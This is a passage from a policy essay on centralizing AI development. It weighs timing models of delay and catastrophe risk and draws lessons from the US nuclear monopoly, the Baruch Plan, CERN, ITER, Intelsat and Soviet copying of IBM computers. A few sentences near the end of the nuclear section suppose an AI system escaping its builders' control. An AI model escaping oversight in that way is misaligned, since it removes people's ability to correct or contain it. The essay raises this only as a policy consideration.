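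In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can test the real system. The best plan is then often to develop AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. Gan gives another reason a pause may cost less than it seems to. A laboratory's computing power keeps growing while it waits, so one that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In Gan's scenario, such a plan lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8% and costs customers 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Customers would get no services for the first two years. Gan models rivals only as a deadline.

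Critics object to how much Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter expected people to quote the paper's life-expectancy result as if it settled policy, although the result depends on assuming away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the interests of existing people could be one part of a fuller moral view. That is reasonable, but anyone who cares about future generations should accept much longer delays, because those generations would lose everything if humanity went extinct but would barely be affected by a few years' wait.

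Bostrom also warns that a pause could go wrong, and the danger depends on who controls it. A leading company can pause only until a competitor catches up, but a government or an international body could keep postponing the launch. Competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant project might have no competitors. If a planned two-year pause has a 10% chance of lasting 50 years, the expected delay is 6.8 years.

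### How a rise in q can reverse the result

None of these models includes the entrenchment probability, q, or the pluralism loss, l. Acemoglu and Lensman come closest, because their damages can include harm to democracy from disinformation. But their planner never abuses power, and neither does the one in Jones's 2023 model. Shulman and Thornley count deaths, so a permanent dictatorship that killed nobody would not count as a loss. Bostrom lists coups and a drift towards totalitarianism among the dangers of a pause, but leaves them out of his calculations.

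The models also obscure disagreements about timing. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from taking risks for growth, and Bostrom notes that the old and sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. A single project would have to choose one date for all of them.

Suppose a single project would cut the catastrophe probability, c, from 20% to 15% and delay AI's benefits by two years. If all the risk it removes is a risk of mass death, the five-point reduction is worth about $32 trillion on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures. A delay that cost Americans 10% of GDP in both years would come to about $5.6 trillion, so the project would easily pass a cost-benefit test.

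Now suppose it also raises q from 23% to 35%, with the value of entrenched control (d) at 0.2 and no loss of pluralism. The table uses the expected value formula and treats the delay as a 1.5% loss, roughly the share of people alive today who would die during it.

| What the comparison includes | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Catastrophe and delay | 0.80 | 0.84 |
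| Catastrophe, delay and entrenched control | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The project stops being worthwhile once q passes about 27.5%, a rise of less than five percentage points. Even if pooled chips brought the benefits two years early, the value with the project would be 0.62, below the 0.65 without it. The project becomes worthwhile again if d is 0.8, which someone who cares mainly about comfortable lives might accept.

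## What the nuclear monopoly and the plan for international control show

Economic models must rely on assumptions about how a monopoly over a dangerous technology would behave, but the United States once ran one. In the 1940s its government built the atomic bomb in a single secret project, then took legal ownership of almost everything nuclear in the country. Parts of this monopoly lasted for decades. In 1946 the United States also proposed an international authority that would own the world's dangerous nuclear activities, but it was never created.

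### The Manhattan Project

The wartime Manhattan Project aimed to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. It didn't merge competing companies, because no company was trying to build one. The realistic alternative was a slower effort in university and British laboratories. Britain had started first, but it merged its programme into the American one as a junior partner.

The Manhattan Project's workforce grew from almost nothing in late 1942 to more than 125,000 people 22 months later. The Congressional Research Service (2009) puts the project's cost at about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five fiscal years, and its peak share of federal spending at 1%. Based on figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the project accounted for about 0.6% of US spending on the war.

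Power went to the president and to Leslie Groves, the army general who ran the project. Harry Truman learned the details only when he became president in April 1945. Germany surrendered the next month, two months before the first test, and its bomb programme had never got far. The original reason for the project, to build a bomb before Germany did, was gone, but the work continued, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. Someone who wants a national AI project in order to beat China should therefore explain who would stop it, or change its purpose, if China fell far behind.

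### What the Atomic Energy Act made illegal

After the war Congress argued mainly about who should run the monopoly. The army backed one bill, and many of the project's scientists backed a rival bill for civilian control, which won. U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) created an Atomic Energy Commission with five members and gave it extraordinary powers:

- The commission owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. It could lend them out for research or medicine, but never enough to make a bomb.
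- It owned every plant that could produce enough material for a bomb, although contractors could operate them.
- Nobody could patent an invention useful only for weapons or for making bomb material. The law revoked existing patents of that kind, with compensation.
- All information about making weapons or bomb material, or using that material to produce power, was secret unless the commission released it. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.
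- The FBI had to investigate people before they could see the secrets.

The Act also banned exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress decided that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Britain restarted its own programme and tested a bomb in 1952. Governments thinking of joining an American-led AI project have reason to ask what would happen to their access afterwards.

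Congress put limits on the commission. To make bombs, it needed the president's consent, renewed at least once a year. Before licensing any commercial use, it had to report on the likely social and economic effects of that use and then wait 90 days while Congress was in session. It also had to refuse licences that would help create a private monopoly, or attach conditions to prevent one.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had no rule about who could use the bombs. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that from Eisenhower's presidency onwards the military held nearly all the weapons, but could use them only with the president's authority, given directly or delegated. The government thus moved the weapons from civilian to military hands but left the most important decision, whether to use them, with one person.

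### How long the monopoly lasted

| Part of the monopoly | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is the only country with the bomb | 1945 | 1949 |
| No private nuclear power plants | 1946 | 1954 |
| The government owns all bomb material | 1946 | 1964 |
| One commission both promotes and regulates nuclear power | 1954 | 1974 |
| No private nuclear weapons | 1946 | Still in force |

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence. It covers construction permits, licence revocation, public hearings and review by the courts (U.S. Congress, 1954). The Atomic Energy Commission now had to both persuade companies to build reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe, so a strict safety decision could hold back the industry it was supposed to create.

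The U.S. Congress had the same two aims, protecting the public and encouraging the industry. It gave them as its reasons in 1957, when it added a finding to the law that the government could pay part of the damages from a nuclear accident and limit what companies owed. These aims fit together when insurance makes sure that victims get paid, but they conflict when a reactor needs an expensive change. The law itself gave the regulator a reason to favour the industry, which is a different problem from regulatory capture by lobbyists.

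In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's environmental rules did not meet the law's requirements. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and divided its work between new regulatory and research bodies, as EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established* recounts. The conflict of interest had lasted 20 years. It could be worse in a national AI project, since the government would be the developer, a major customer and the regulator.

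As the table shows, Congress dismantled most of the nuclear monopoly with ordinary laws, which is some reassurance to people who worry that a single AI project could never be undone. But Congress gave up the civilian parts, which mattered less to national security, and kept the monopoly on weapons. Civilian and military uses would be much harder to separate if the same AI model could run a hospital and plan a war.

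### What the monopoly failed to prevent

No company or private group has ever built an atomic bomb. The Act is part of the reason, but probably a small part, because enriching uranium or making plutonium took enormous factories that few private groups could have paid for or hidden.

The monopoly did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the American project from Britain, passed secrets to Soviet intelligence. According to the Wilson Center, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, wrote requests for technical information.

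The American government also gave away some information itself when it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had made the bomb, in August 1945. Groves supported publication, partly to make clear what people could safely discuss, and wrongly thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem with the reactors at Hanford, where the project made its plutonium. Groves had the passage removed from the second edition, but the Soviets found the passage by comparing the two editions.

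Secrecy may not have delayed rivals by much. In March 1946 a State Department committee considered what the United States would have to reveal to start talks on international control. It estimated that this information might save a rival as much as a year in a five-year programme. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union more information than that, so his spying may have saved it more than a year, but it still had to find the uranium and build the factories.

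The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States did. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science advisers, had predicted in 1944 that the American lead would last three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Groves expected it to last much longer because he thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use it. American planners assumed in one war plan that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. People guarding a secret may be poor judges of how well the secrecy is working, which is a reason to distrust a national AI project's own estimate of its lead.

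During the monopoly, several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. *The Manhattan Trap* expects the country that is behind in an AI race to consider an attack, but in the 1940s people in the leading country considered one. Zaidi and Dafoe say that the public was tired of war, and that the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and didn't know where to aim them. Many officials were also so confident of their lead that they saw no need to hurry. Better intelligence might therefore have made war more likely.

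### A monopoly for the United Nations

The same State Department committee, chaired by Dean Acheson, asked five consultants to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. The other three were business executives. The group wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which aimed to prevent an arms race and surprise attacks.

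The consultants first considered inspections and concluded that inspections alone could not work. Developing nuclear power and developing bombs involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. Good scientists wouldn't want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon know less than the people they were checking.

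They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out the dangerous work itself:

1. It would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of every useful deposit.
2. It would own and run the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium.
3. It would spread its plants and stockpiles among different countries.
4. It would license countries to do safer work, such as medical research, and lease them material that they supposedly couldn't use in a bomb.
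5. It would do all research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of new ways to make a bomb.
6. The United States would hand over its knowledge, plants and bombs in stages.

This would make cheating easier to recognize. Any uranium mine that the Authority didn't run would be illegal, so nobody would need to find out what its owner intended. The Authority couldn't defend its plants against their host countries. But if one country seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs and could respond. The plan therefore offered warning of an arms race more than a guarantee against one.

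Barnard and colleagues also worried about concentrating too much power. They wanted countries and companies to keep all the work that was reasonably safe, because too much central authority might "make the price of security seem too high". They said less about who would control the Authority. They suggested that part of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, could oversee it much as Congress oversees government agencies.

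The plan had a technical flaw too. It relied on "denaturing", which meant treating uranium or plutonium so that a country could use it for power but not for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe say this is not technically possible, though people at the time believed it was. Some of the work that the consultants called safe was therefore dangerous. The consultants did expect the line between safe and dangerous work to move as science advanced, and they gave the Authority the job of checking it. A similar check would be sensible for anyone deciding which AI models need a licence.

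### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. *The Baruch Plan* (June 1946) kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Baruch warned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving little time for debate.

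The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes enforcement as Baruch's one major change to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think he changed more, since he also gave private companies a larger part in mining and refining, and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. The demand for a survey was only partly new, because the consultants had also wanted the Authority to start with raw materials.

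The quarrel over the veto may have been pointless. If a country broke the treaty and started building bombs, the others could go to war with it whatever happened in the Security Council. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann both made this criticism. But Baruch had told the public that the veto issue was crucial, which made it hard for him to compromise.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Under the plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until late in the process and could have continued making them for much of it. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and its secret sites near the start. If the talks then broke down, the Americans would have had the bombs and a list of targets. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, told Truman that the Soviets had only two cards, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium, and that the United States was asking to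 see both before deciding whether to play.

The Soviets also expected the United States to control the Authority in practice, because it and its allies had most of the votes at the United Nations. The veto was the Soviets' main protection against that majority. Foreign inspectors would have threatened their closed dictatorship whoever controlled the Authority.

The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko instead proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons and requiring countries to destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and stricter controls would come later. The United States was rapidly reducing its army and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, so it had no interest in giving it up first.

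The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November 1946, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose inspection altogether, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. The proposal may have been mostly for show, since in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

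The American side wasn't very sincere either. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. At the end of December, ten members of the UN commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could go no further.

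### Plans that nobody will adopt

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They doubt that better diplomacy would have saved it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, and neither country trusted the other to finish the process. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as two countries with equal military power or a Soviet leadership willing to accept second place.

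Zaidi and Dafoe also draw more hopeful lessons. A frightening technology can quickly make radical ideas respectable, and experts can turn those ideas into official policy. But the support may be shallow or cynical, and domestic politics can get in the way. In 1946 American scientists spent much of their energy on the fight over civilian control at home, which left them less to spend on examining the international plan. Secrecy also left officials and the public badly informed. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into the outcome of a single case, and put more weight on how people behaved during it.

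*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that for AI, too, a single monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. An estimate of a plan's value therefore has to include the chance that governments adopt it. Suppose a global laboratory would raise the expected value of the future by 0.20 but has a 5% chance of adoption, while a weaker treaty would raise it by 0.04 and has a 40% chance. Weighted by those chances, the laboratory is worth 0.010 and the treaty 0.016. These figures are invented, but they show how the weaker plan could be the better one to campaign for.

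After the Baruch Plan failed, the arms race raised the number of nuclear bombs from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. In 1957 governments set up the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but doesn't own the world's uranium. Barnard and colleagues had called the chances of safety "hopeless" if countries did the dangerous work themselves. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Either Barnard and colleagues were too pessimistic or the world has been lucky, and we can't tell which from a single history.

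### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

The plan for international control depended on uranium. Barnard and colleagues admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. AI chips are harder to control than uranium but easier than clay or iron. Few factories can make the best ones, and large data centres are hard to hide, but businesses use the same chips for countless harmless purposes. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed, while physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb. Someone who copies a model's weights needs only computers to run it, whereas a thief who steals uranium still has to build a weapon.

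The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP in its peak year (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The same share today would be roughly $125 billion, so the government could afford a national AI project. But it built the nuclear industry itself, while it would have to take AI over from private investors. It also couldn't make the subject secret from the start, because researchers around the world already know how to train large models.

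Nobody knew in 1946 whether atomic energy would be worth much to the economy, so restricting it seemed to sacrifice little. AI is already useful in most industries, so a similar monopoly would do more harm through delay and lost variety. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country can survive an attack and strike back, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. That would make it harder to persuade a leading country to stop.

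Agreement could be easier to reach on AI than on atomic bombs because an AI system, unlike a bomb, might escape the control of the country that builds it. Fear of this could give each government its own reason to hold back. Stalin had no such reason, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race.

The American nuclear monopoly didn't turn the president into a dictator, but this is weak evidence that an AI monopoly would be safe. Truman could destroy a city, yet he still needed soldiers, officials and voters to govern his own country. A president with a monopoly on advanced AI might need far fewer of them.

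## What CERN, ITER, Intelsat and Soviet computing show

Nobody ever set up the international atomic authority proposed in 1946, so we have no record of how such a body behaves. Four programmes that went ahead offer some evidence. CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that European states own jointly. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. Intelsat ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies switched most of their civilian computer industry to copying an American machine.

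### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, when particle accelerators had become too expensive for most of them to build alone and many of their physicists were leaving for the United States. Each member has one vote on the council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. Members contribute mostly cash, which CERN's managers spend on machines at a single site. CERN had 25 members by 2025. Experiments there found the W and Z particles in 1983 and the Higgs boson in 2012.

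CERN's cost overruns have been fairly ordinary. It approved the Large Hadron Collider in the mid-1990s with a budget of 2.6 billion Swiss francs. A review in 2001 found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million francs (18%) more, and it opened about three years late.

CERN never had a monopoly on particle physics, because its members kept their national laboratories and the United States ran competing accelerators. Physicists discovered the top quark at one of the American accelerators in 1995. Inside CERN, two competing teams built detectors of different designs, ATLAS and CMS, and each team could check the other's evidence for the Higgs boson. A single AI project could copy this by paying two teams to develop models independently, although both would answer to the same director.

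CERN probably worked mainly because no member had much to gain by leaving or cheating. Its convention says it shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results, so there were no secrets to steal. A country that left would save its fee, but its physicists would lose their place at the best machines. When a CERN researcher invented the World Wide Web, the laboratory gave the software away, and American companies made much of the money. Governments could tolerate that because the Web was an unexpected by-product, but they would be much less relaxed about AGI, which could be worth more than everything else their economies produce.

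Euratom is a closer comparison for a technology with commercial value. Six western European countries, five of them founders of CERN, set it up in 1957 to develop nuclear power together. Each country with a serious nuclear industry soon put most of its effort into its own reactors, because it wanted its own companies to win the orders. People who call for a "CERN for AI" therefore need to explain why countries would pool their work on AI as they did in particle physics, when they mostly did not in nuclear power.

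### ITER's budget and schedule

ITER has seven members: the European Union (through Euratom), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They signed the agreement in 2006. The reactor is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, which would show that fusion could work as a source of energy. Europe pays 5/11 of the construction costs and the other members pay 1/11 each. The members must agree unanimously on the most important decisions.

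The early figures in the table come from the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017) and the later ones from the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings* (2025).

| Plan | Estimated cost to Europe | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Original, based on a 2001 design | €2.7 billion (2008 prices) | 2016, first plasma |
| 2010 | €6.6 billion up to 2020 (2008 prices) | About 2019–2020 |
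| 2016 | €18.2 billion up to 2035 (2017 prices) | 2025, first plasma |
| 2024 | €25.8 billion (2024 prices) | 2034, research |

The original estimate for all of ITER's construction was €5.9 billion. By July 2010 the members put the total at about €16 billion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fusion is not free*. The estimates cover somewhat different activities, so the increase is smaller than it looks, but inflation explains only a small part of it.

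ITER has no official total cost today. The parts that members build themselves make up more than 80% of the price (Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats*), and most governments don't have to publish what they spent on them. The US Department of Energy once estimated the total by scaling up from the American share, but ITER rejected the result (Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project*). Scaling up Europe's €25.8 billion the same way gives about €57 billion, but the other members may build their parts more cheaply.

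The delay since 2016 is less bad than the nine years in the table suggest. The first plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief, low-energy test with little scientific value, whereas the machine that starts in 2034 will be more complete and will be used for 27 months of substantive research, according to ITER (2024). Full magnetic energy has slipped by three years, to 2036, and operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for the main experiments, has slipped by four, to 2039 (ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation*).

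### How contributions in kind slowed ITER down

ITER's members wanted their own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so they agreed to contribute mostly components instead of money. Each component has a fixed value in credits. A member earns the credits when the central organization accepts the work, whatever the work cost, according to *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) from Fusion for Energy, the Barcelona agency that delivers Europe's share.

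This meant that the central organization could change a design without paying for most of the consequences. If a change saved the centre €1 million but added €10 million to a member's manufacturing costs, the centre's budget would improve even though the project as a whole would be €9 million worse off. The European Commission describes something like this happening with the reactor building, which Europe had to supply. The building's specifications kept changing, partly because the components planned for it kept changing, and stricter safety rules after the Fukushima accident added to the problem. By the end of 2015, Fusion for Energy put its overruns at more than €2 billion.

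Nobody was clearly in charge of ITER, either. The central organization had seven deputy directors-general, one for each member, and Fusion for Energy had five directors in nine years. In 2015 a new director-general took authority over all technical matters and cut the number of deputies to two. ITER also set up a reserve fund, paid for out of the members' cash contributions, to cover design changes that the central organization asked for, which gave it a reason to ask for fewer.

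Results have improved, though not immediately. ITER (2025) reported that the project was somewhat ahead of its 2024 schedule and spending less than planned. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of the reactor vessel's nine sections almost six months early (World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026)). The 2024 schedule is easier to beat than the original one, however. The project's structure also doesn't explain all the delays, because the early design was immature, many components were the first of their kind, some needed repairs, and the pandemic slowed down factories.

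The 2015 reform centralized ITER's management but not its ownership. A similar reform would probably speed up a joint AI project too. But it would weaken one of the protections that joint ownership is meant to provide, because a technical director with full authority over the most capable AI systems is much more dangerous than one with the same authority over a reactor.

All seven ITER members were still in the project when its council met in June 2026 (ITER, 2026). Russia has kept its role despite EU sanctions (Euronews, *Europe has cut ties with Russia*, 2026), whereas CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024. Russia was never a member of CERN, but it is harder to push out of ITER because it is a full member and makes some of the parts. Contributions in kind may therefore have both slowed ITER down and kept it together.

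ITER's future is less secure than its membership suggests. The EU cut Fusion for Energy's budget for 2023–2025 by about €1.05 billion, which is 19% of what it had authorized for 2021–2027. The ITER agreement expires in 2042, and even with the ten-year extension the council can grant, it would end before the 2024 plan does in 2059. The European Court of Auditors warns that members may refuse the extension, and that fusion projects elsewhere could make ITER less relevant. An AI project that ran this late would run that risk from competitors within months, unless it had a monopoly, in which case everyone would have to wait for it.

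### Intelsat's temporary American majority

In the early 1960s the United States had the only rockets in the West that could put a communications satellite into a high orbit. It could have built a network alone and sold access, but it negotiated an agreement, signed in August 1964, to create "a single global commercial communications satellite system" with other countries as part-owners. Fifteen countries signed on the first day, and the agreement took effect at once for 11 of them, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010).

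The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets each member's share of the satellites and of the votes equal to its share of the investment. The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company that Congress had authorized in 1962, held the American share of 61% and managed the system. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, and Vatican City 0.05%.

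A simple majority vote would have let the United States decide everything, so for important matters, such as the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. The United States could reach that margin with Britain and France, but not with Britain alone or with France and West Germany, whose votes together came to 12.2. The other members had only 39 votes between them, so they could never pass anything important over American opposition, and they could block an American proposal only if members with more than 26.5 of those votes withheld them. For certain urgent decisions still unresolved after 60 days, the margin dropped to 8.5, just above Britain's share.

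The agreement let other countries join later and reduced everyone's share to make room for them. But it capped the latecomers' combined original shares at 17%, so their joining couldn't push the American share below about 50.6%.

These terms were supposed to be temporary. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the members were to aim for a new agreement by 1970. But the interim terms would continue until a replacement came into force, so a country that liked them could stall.

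The United States didn't stall forever. Preparations started early, and the US government's *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* dates from October 1967. A conference opened in Washington in February 1969, but the members didn't agree on a text until 1971. The agreement came into force on February 12, 1973, three years after the target, once two-thirds of the member states had accepted it (the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981)). Those states also had to hold two-thirds of the investment, so the United States could have blocked it.

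Under the new agreement, every state had one vote in an assembly. The board that made most business decisions kept weighted voting, but no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Investment shares followed each country's use of the system, and over the next few years Intelsat's own staff took over management from Comsat. SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*, an archival record, notes that the United States was still the dominant power. The American share kept falling, to roughly a quarter in the 1980s, as other countries used the satellites more.

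Intelsat's own position then weakened. Its members had promised not to set up rival international systems that would do it significant economic harm. In 1984 President Reagan decided that private competitors were in the national interest. One of them, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in 1988, the same year the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened. Congress then pressed for privatization, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. It filed for bankruptcy protection in 2020, and the Luxembourg company SES bought it in 2025.

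By most standards Intelsat was a success. It had satellites over all three major oceans in July 1969, two years later than planned but in time for people around the world to watch the Moon landing. It is also the best case on record of a dominant country accepting a temporary arrangement that later reduced that country's control, which is why Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) takes it as a model.

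### Whether the United States would do it for AI

There are several reasons to doubt that the United States would accept a deal like Intelsat for a technology that conferred decisive power. International calls had to connect to foreign telephone systems, which foreign governments controlled, and those governments also had to approve and pay for the ground stations. A purely American network would therefore have been worth little abroad. Superintelligence would be valuable to its owner even if every other country refused to use it. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan do have some leverage over AI because they supply essential parts of the chip industry, but that leverage might not last once the leading project had enough chips.

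The United States also kept the most sensitive technology out of the deal. The 1964 agreement excluded rockets, the part most closely related to nuclear missiles, from both the shared costs and the shared inventions. It covered only commercial communications, so the American armed forces could have their own satellites. When France and West Germany wanted an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, the United States insisted that they not use the satellites commercially. Europe responded by building the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979. The United States shared control of the service while trying to keep control of the technology that made it possible, but in AI the service and the dangerous technology are largely the same thing.

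Interim terms could also last too long. Intelsat's, which gave the United States a majority, lasted from 1964 to 1973. If AI took over AI research in 18 months, as in the full-speed case in Gan's model, an American majority that lasted even half as long would cover the whole transition. The other members would be relying on the United States to keep its promise to renegotiate after it no longer needed them.

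On the other hand, a government that feared losing control of its own AI might want partners who could help it slow down. Intelsat also shows that American leaders sometimes value foreign goodwill enough to give up a majority they could have kept. So it seems the United States might accept an Intelsat-style agreement while it is still unsure how powerful AI will become. It would be less likely to accept one after that became clear.

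### The Soviet decision to copy IBM

By the mid-1960s Soviet engineers had designed many computers, and some were good. The BESM-6, from Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow, could do about a million operations a second and went into production around 1968. But there were too few machines, and different families could not run each other's programs, so every group of users had to write much of its own software.

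IBM had announced a solution to the compatibility problem in 1964 with its System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. In 1969, after a long argument, Soviet officials chose the System/360 architecture as the standard for a "Unified System" that the Soviet Union would build with its East European allies. Western export controls kept the engineers from buying IBM's machines in quantity, so they had to make the hardware themselves, but it would run programs written for IBM machines.

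Lebedev opposed the decision. So did Bashir Rameev, who designed the Ural computers and preferred working with the British firm ICL, which was open to a partnership. The Ural and Minsk families ended over the next few years, and many of their designers moved to the Unified System. But factories kept making the domestically designed BESM-6 into the 1980s, and Lebedev's institute developed the Elbrus computers, mainly for the military. So planners kept some independent research for the uses that mattered most to them, and standardized the rest.

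Historians disagree about the result. Seymour Goodman, an American specialist who studied the programme in the 1970s, credited it with giving the Soviet bloc far more computers, compatible with one another, and a huge stock of software that the bloc could not have written quickly itself. Boris Malinovsky, a Ukrainian computer engineer who later wrote a history of the field, considered the decision a grave mistake that broke up strong design teams and condemned the country to follow its rival. The first Unified System machines went into production in about 1972, eight years after IBM announced the machines they copied and two years after it announced their successor, the System/370. The next Soviet series copied the System/370.

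Fujitsu and Hitachi also built computers that ran IBM's software and did very well, so copying IBM wasn't foolish in itself. But they had better components, they competed with each other, and their customers could go elsewhere. Soviet factories had trouble making reliable chips and disk drives whatever the design, so a domestic line of computers might have fallen just as far behind. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much harm the single standard did, but it better shows how hard such a choice is to reverse, because after a few years the factories, the training and the software all depended on it. For AI, the equivalent danger is that a single project commits a country to one method of building or controlling AI before anyone knows which method is best.

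### What a comparison of the four allows

| | CERN | ITER | Intelsat | Unified System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Basic physics | Show that fusion power can work | Worldwide satellite links | Compatible computers |
| Members | 12 states, later 25 | 7 | 11 states at first, over 80 by 1973 | Soviet Union and allies |
| Votes | One per state | Unanimity on major matters | By investment | Soviet government dominant |
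| Funding | Mostly cash, by national income | Mostly components | Cash, by share | State budgets |
| Monopoly | No | No | Nearly, at first | Nearly, for large civilian computers |
| Result | Major discoveries | Not yet running | Global coverage by 1969 | Many machines, years out of date |
| Main cost | Modest overruns | Large overruns and delay | Held back competitors | Lost domestic designs |
| Change of control | More members, same rules | More authority for the director since 2015 | US share fell, then privatization | Ended with the Soviet bloc |

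The safest inference is that joint projects may move faster when members contribute cash for one body to spend than when they contribute components. CERN and Intelsat pooled cash this way, and both had working equipment within a few years. ITER collected components from seven governments and has taken decades. With so few cases, the difference could easily have other causes, since a fusion reactor is harder to build than an early communications satellite. The cases also suggest that countries share control more readily when they need one another and when losing a vote doesn't threaten their security.

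Selection bias makes even these inferences shaky. People looking for precedents find the famous programmes, and successes tend to stay famous. Suppose governments start 20 joint projects, of which 4 succeed and 16 fail. If people remember all the successes but only 2 of the failures, the success rate seems to be two in three when it is one in five. Few proposals for an international AI laboratory mention the European Launcher Development Organisation, which began in the 1960s with Britain, France and West Germany each building one stage of a rocket. It never put a satellite into orbit, and its members gave up on the rocket in 1973. Plans that never started, like the one for atomic energy, are even easier to leave out.

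Opponents of centralization can show the same bias if they remember ITER's budget and the Soviet copies of IBM computers but forget the national projects and private companies that failed just as expensively. The United States, for example, cancelled its own particle accelerator project, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. A fair test would list every large technology programme of a given period, joint or not, before looking at how each turned out.

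Even a complete list would not show what would have happened without centralization. Nobody knows whether competing satellite companies in 1964 would have connected poor countries later or more cheaply, or what Soviet engineers would have built with another ten years of support for their own designs. The people who chose centralization also often did so because the alternative already looked bad.

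The cases also provide evidence about delay, the pluralism loss (l), and whether governments keep their bargains, but hardly any about the entrenchment probability (q). In all four, the people in charge depended on many others who could refuse to cooperate. Comsat needed foreign telephone authorities, ITER's director needs seven governments to keep sending parts, and Soviet planners needed engineers to build the machines. Advanced AI might replace the people who can check its owners, which none of these technologies could do.

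## Safeguards that could lower the costs, and whether they would last

If AI can replace the officials, soldiers and engineers who might refuse an order, the founders of a single project would need other ways to stop its leaders from abusing it. The most detailed design is "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026 and based on the satellite consortium Intelsat. Its draft treaty lets readers work out who would win a particular dispute.

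### The rules of "Intelsat for AGI"

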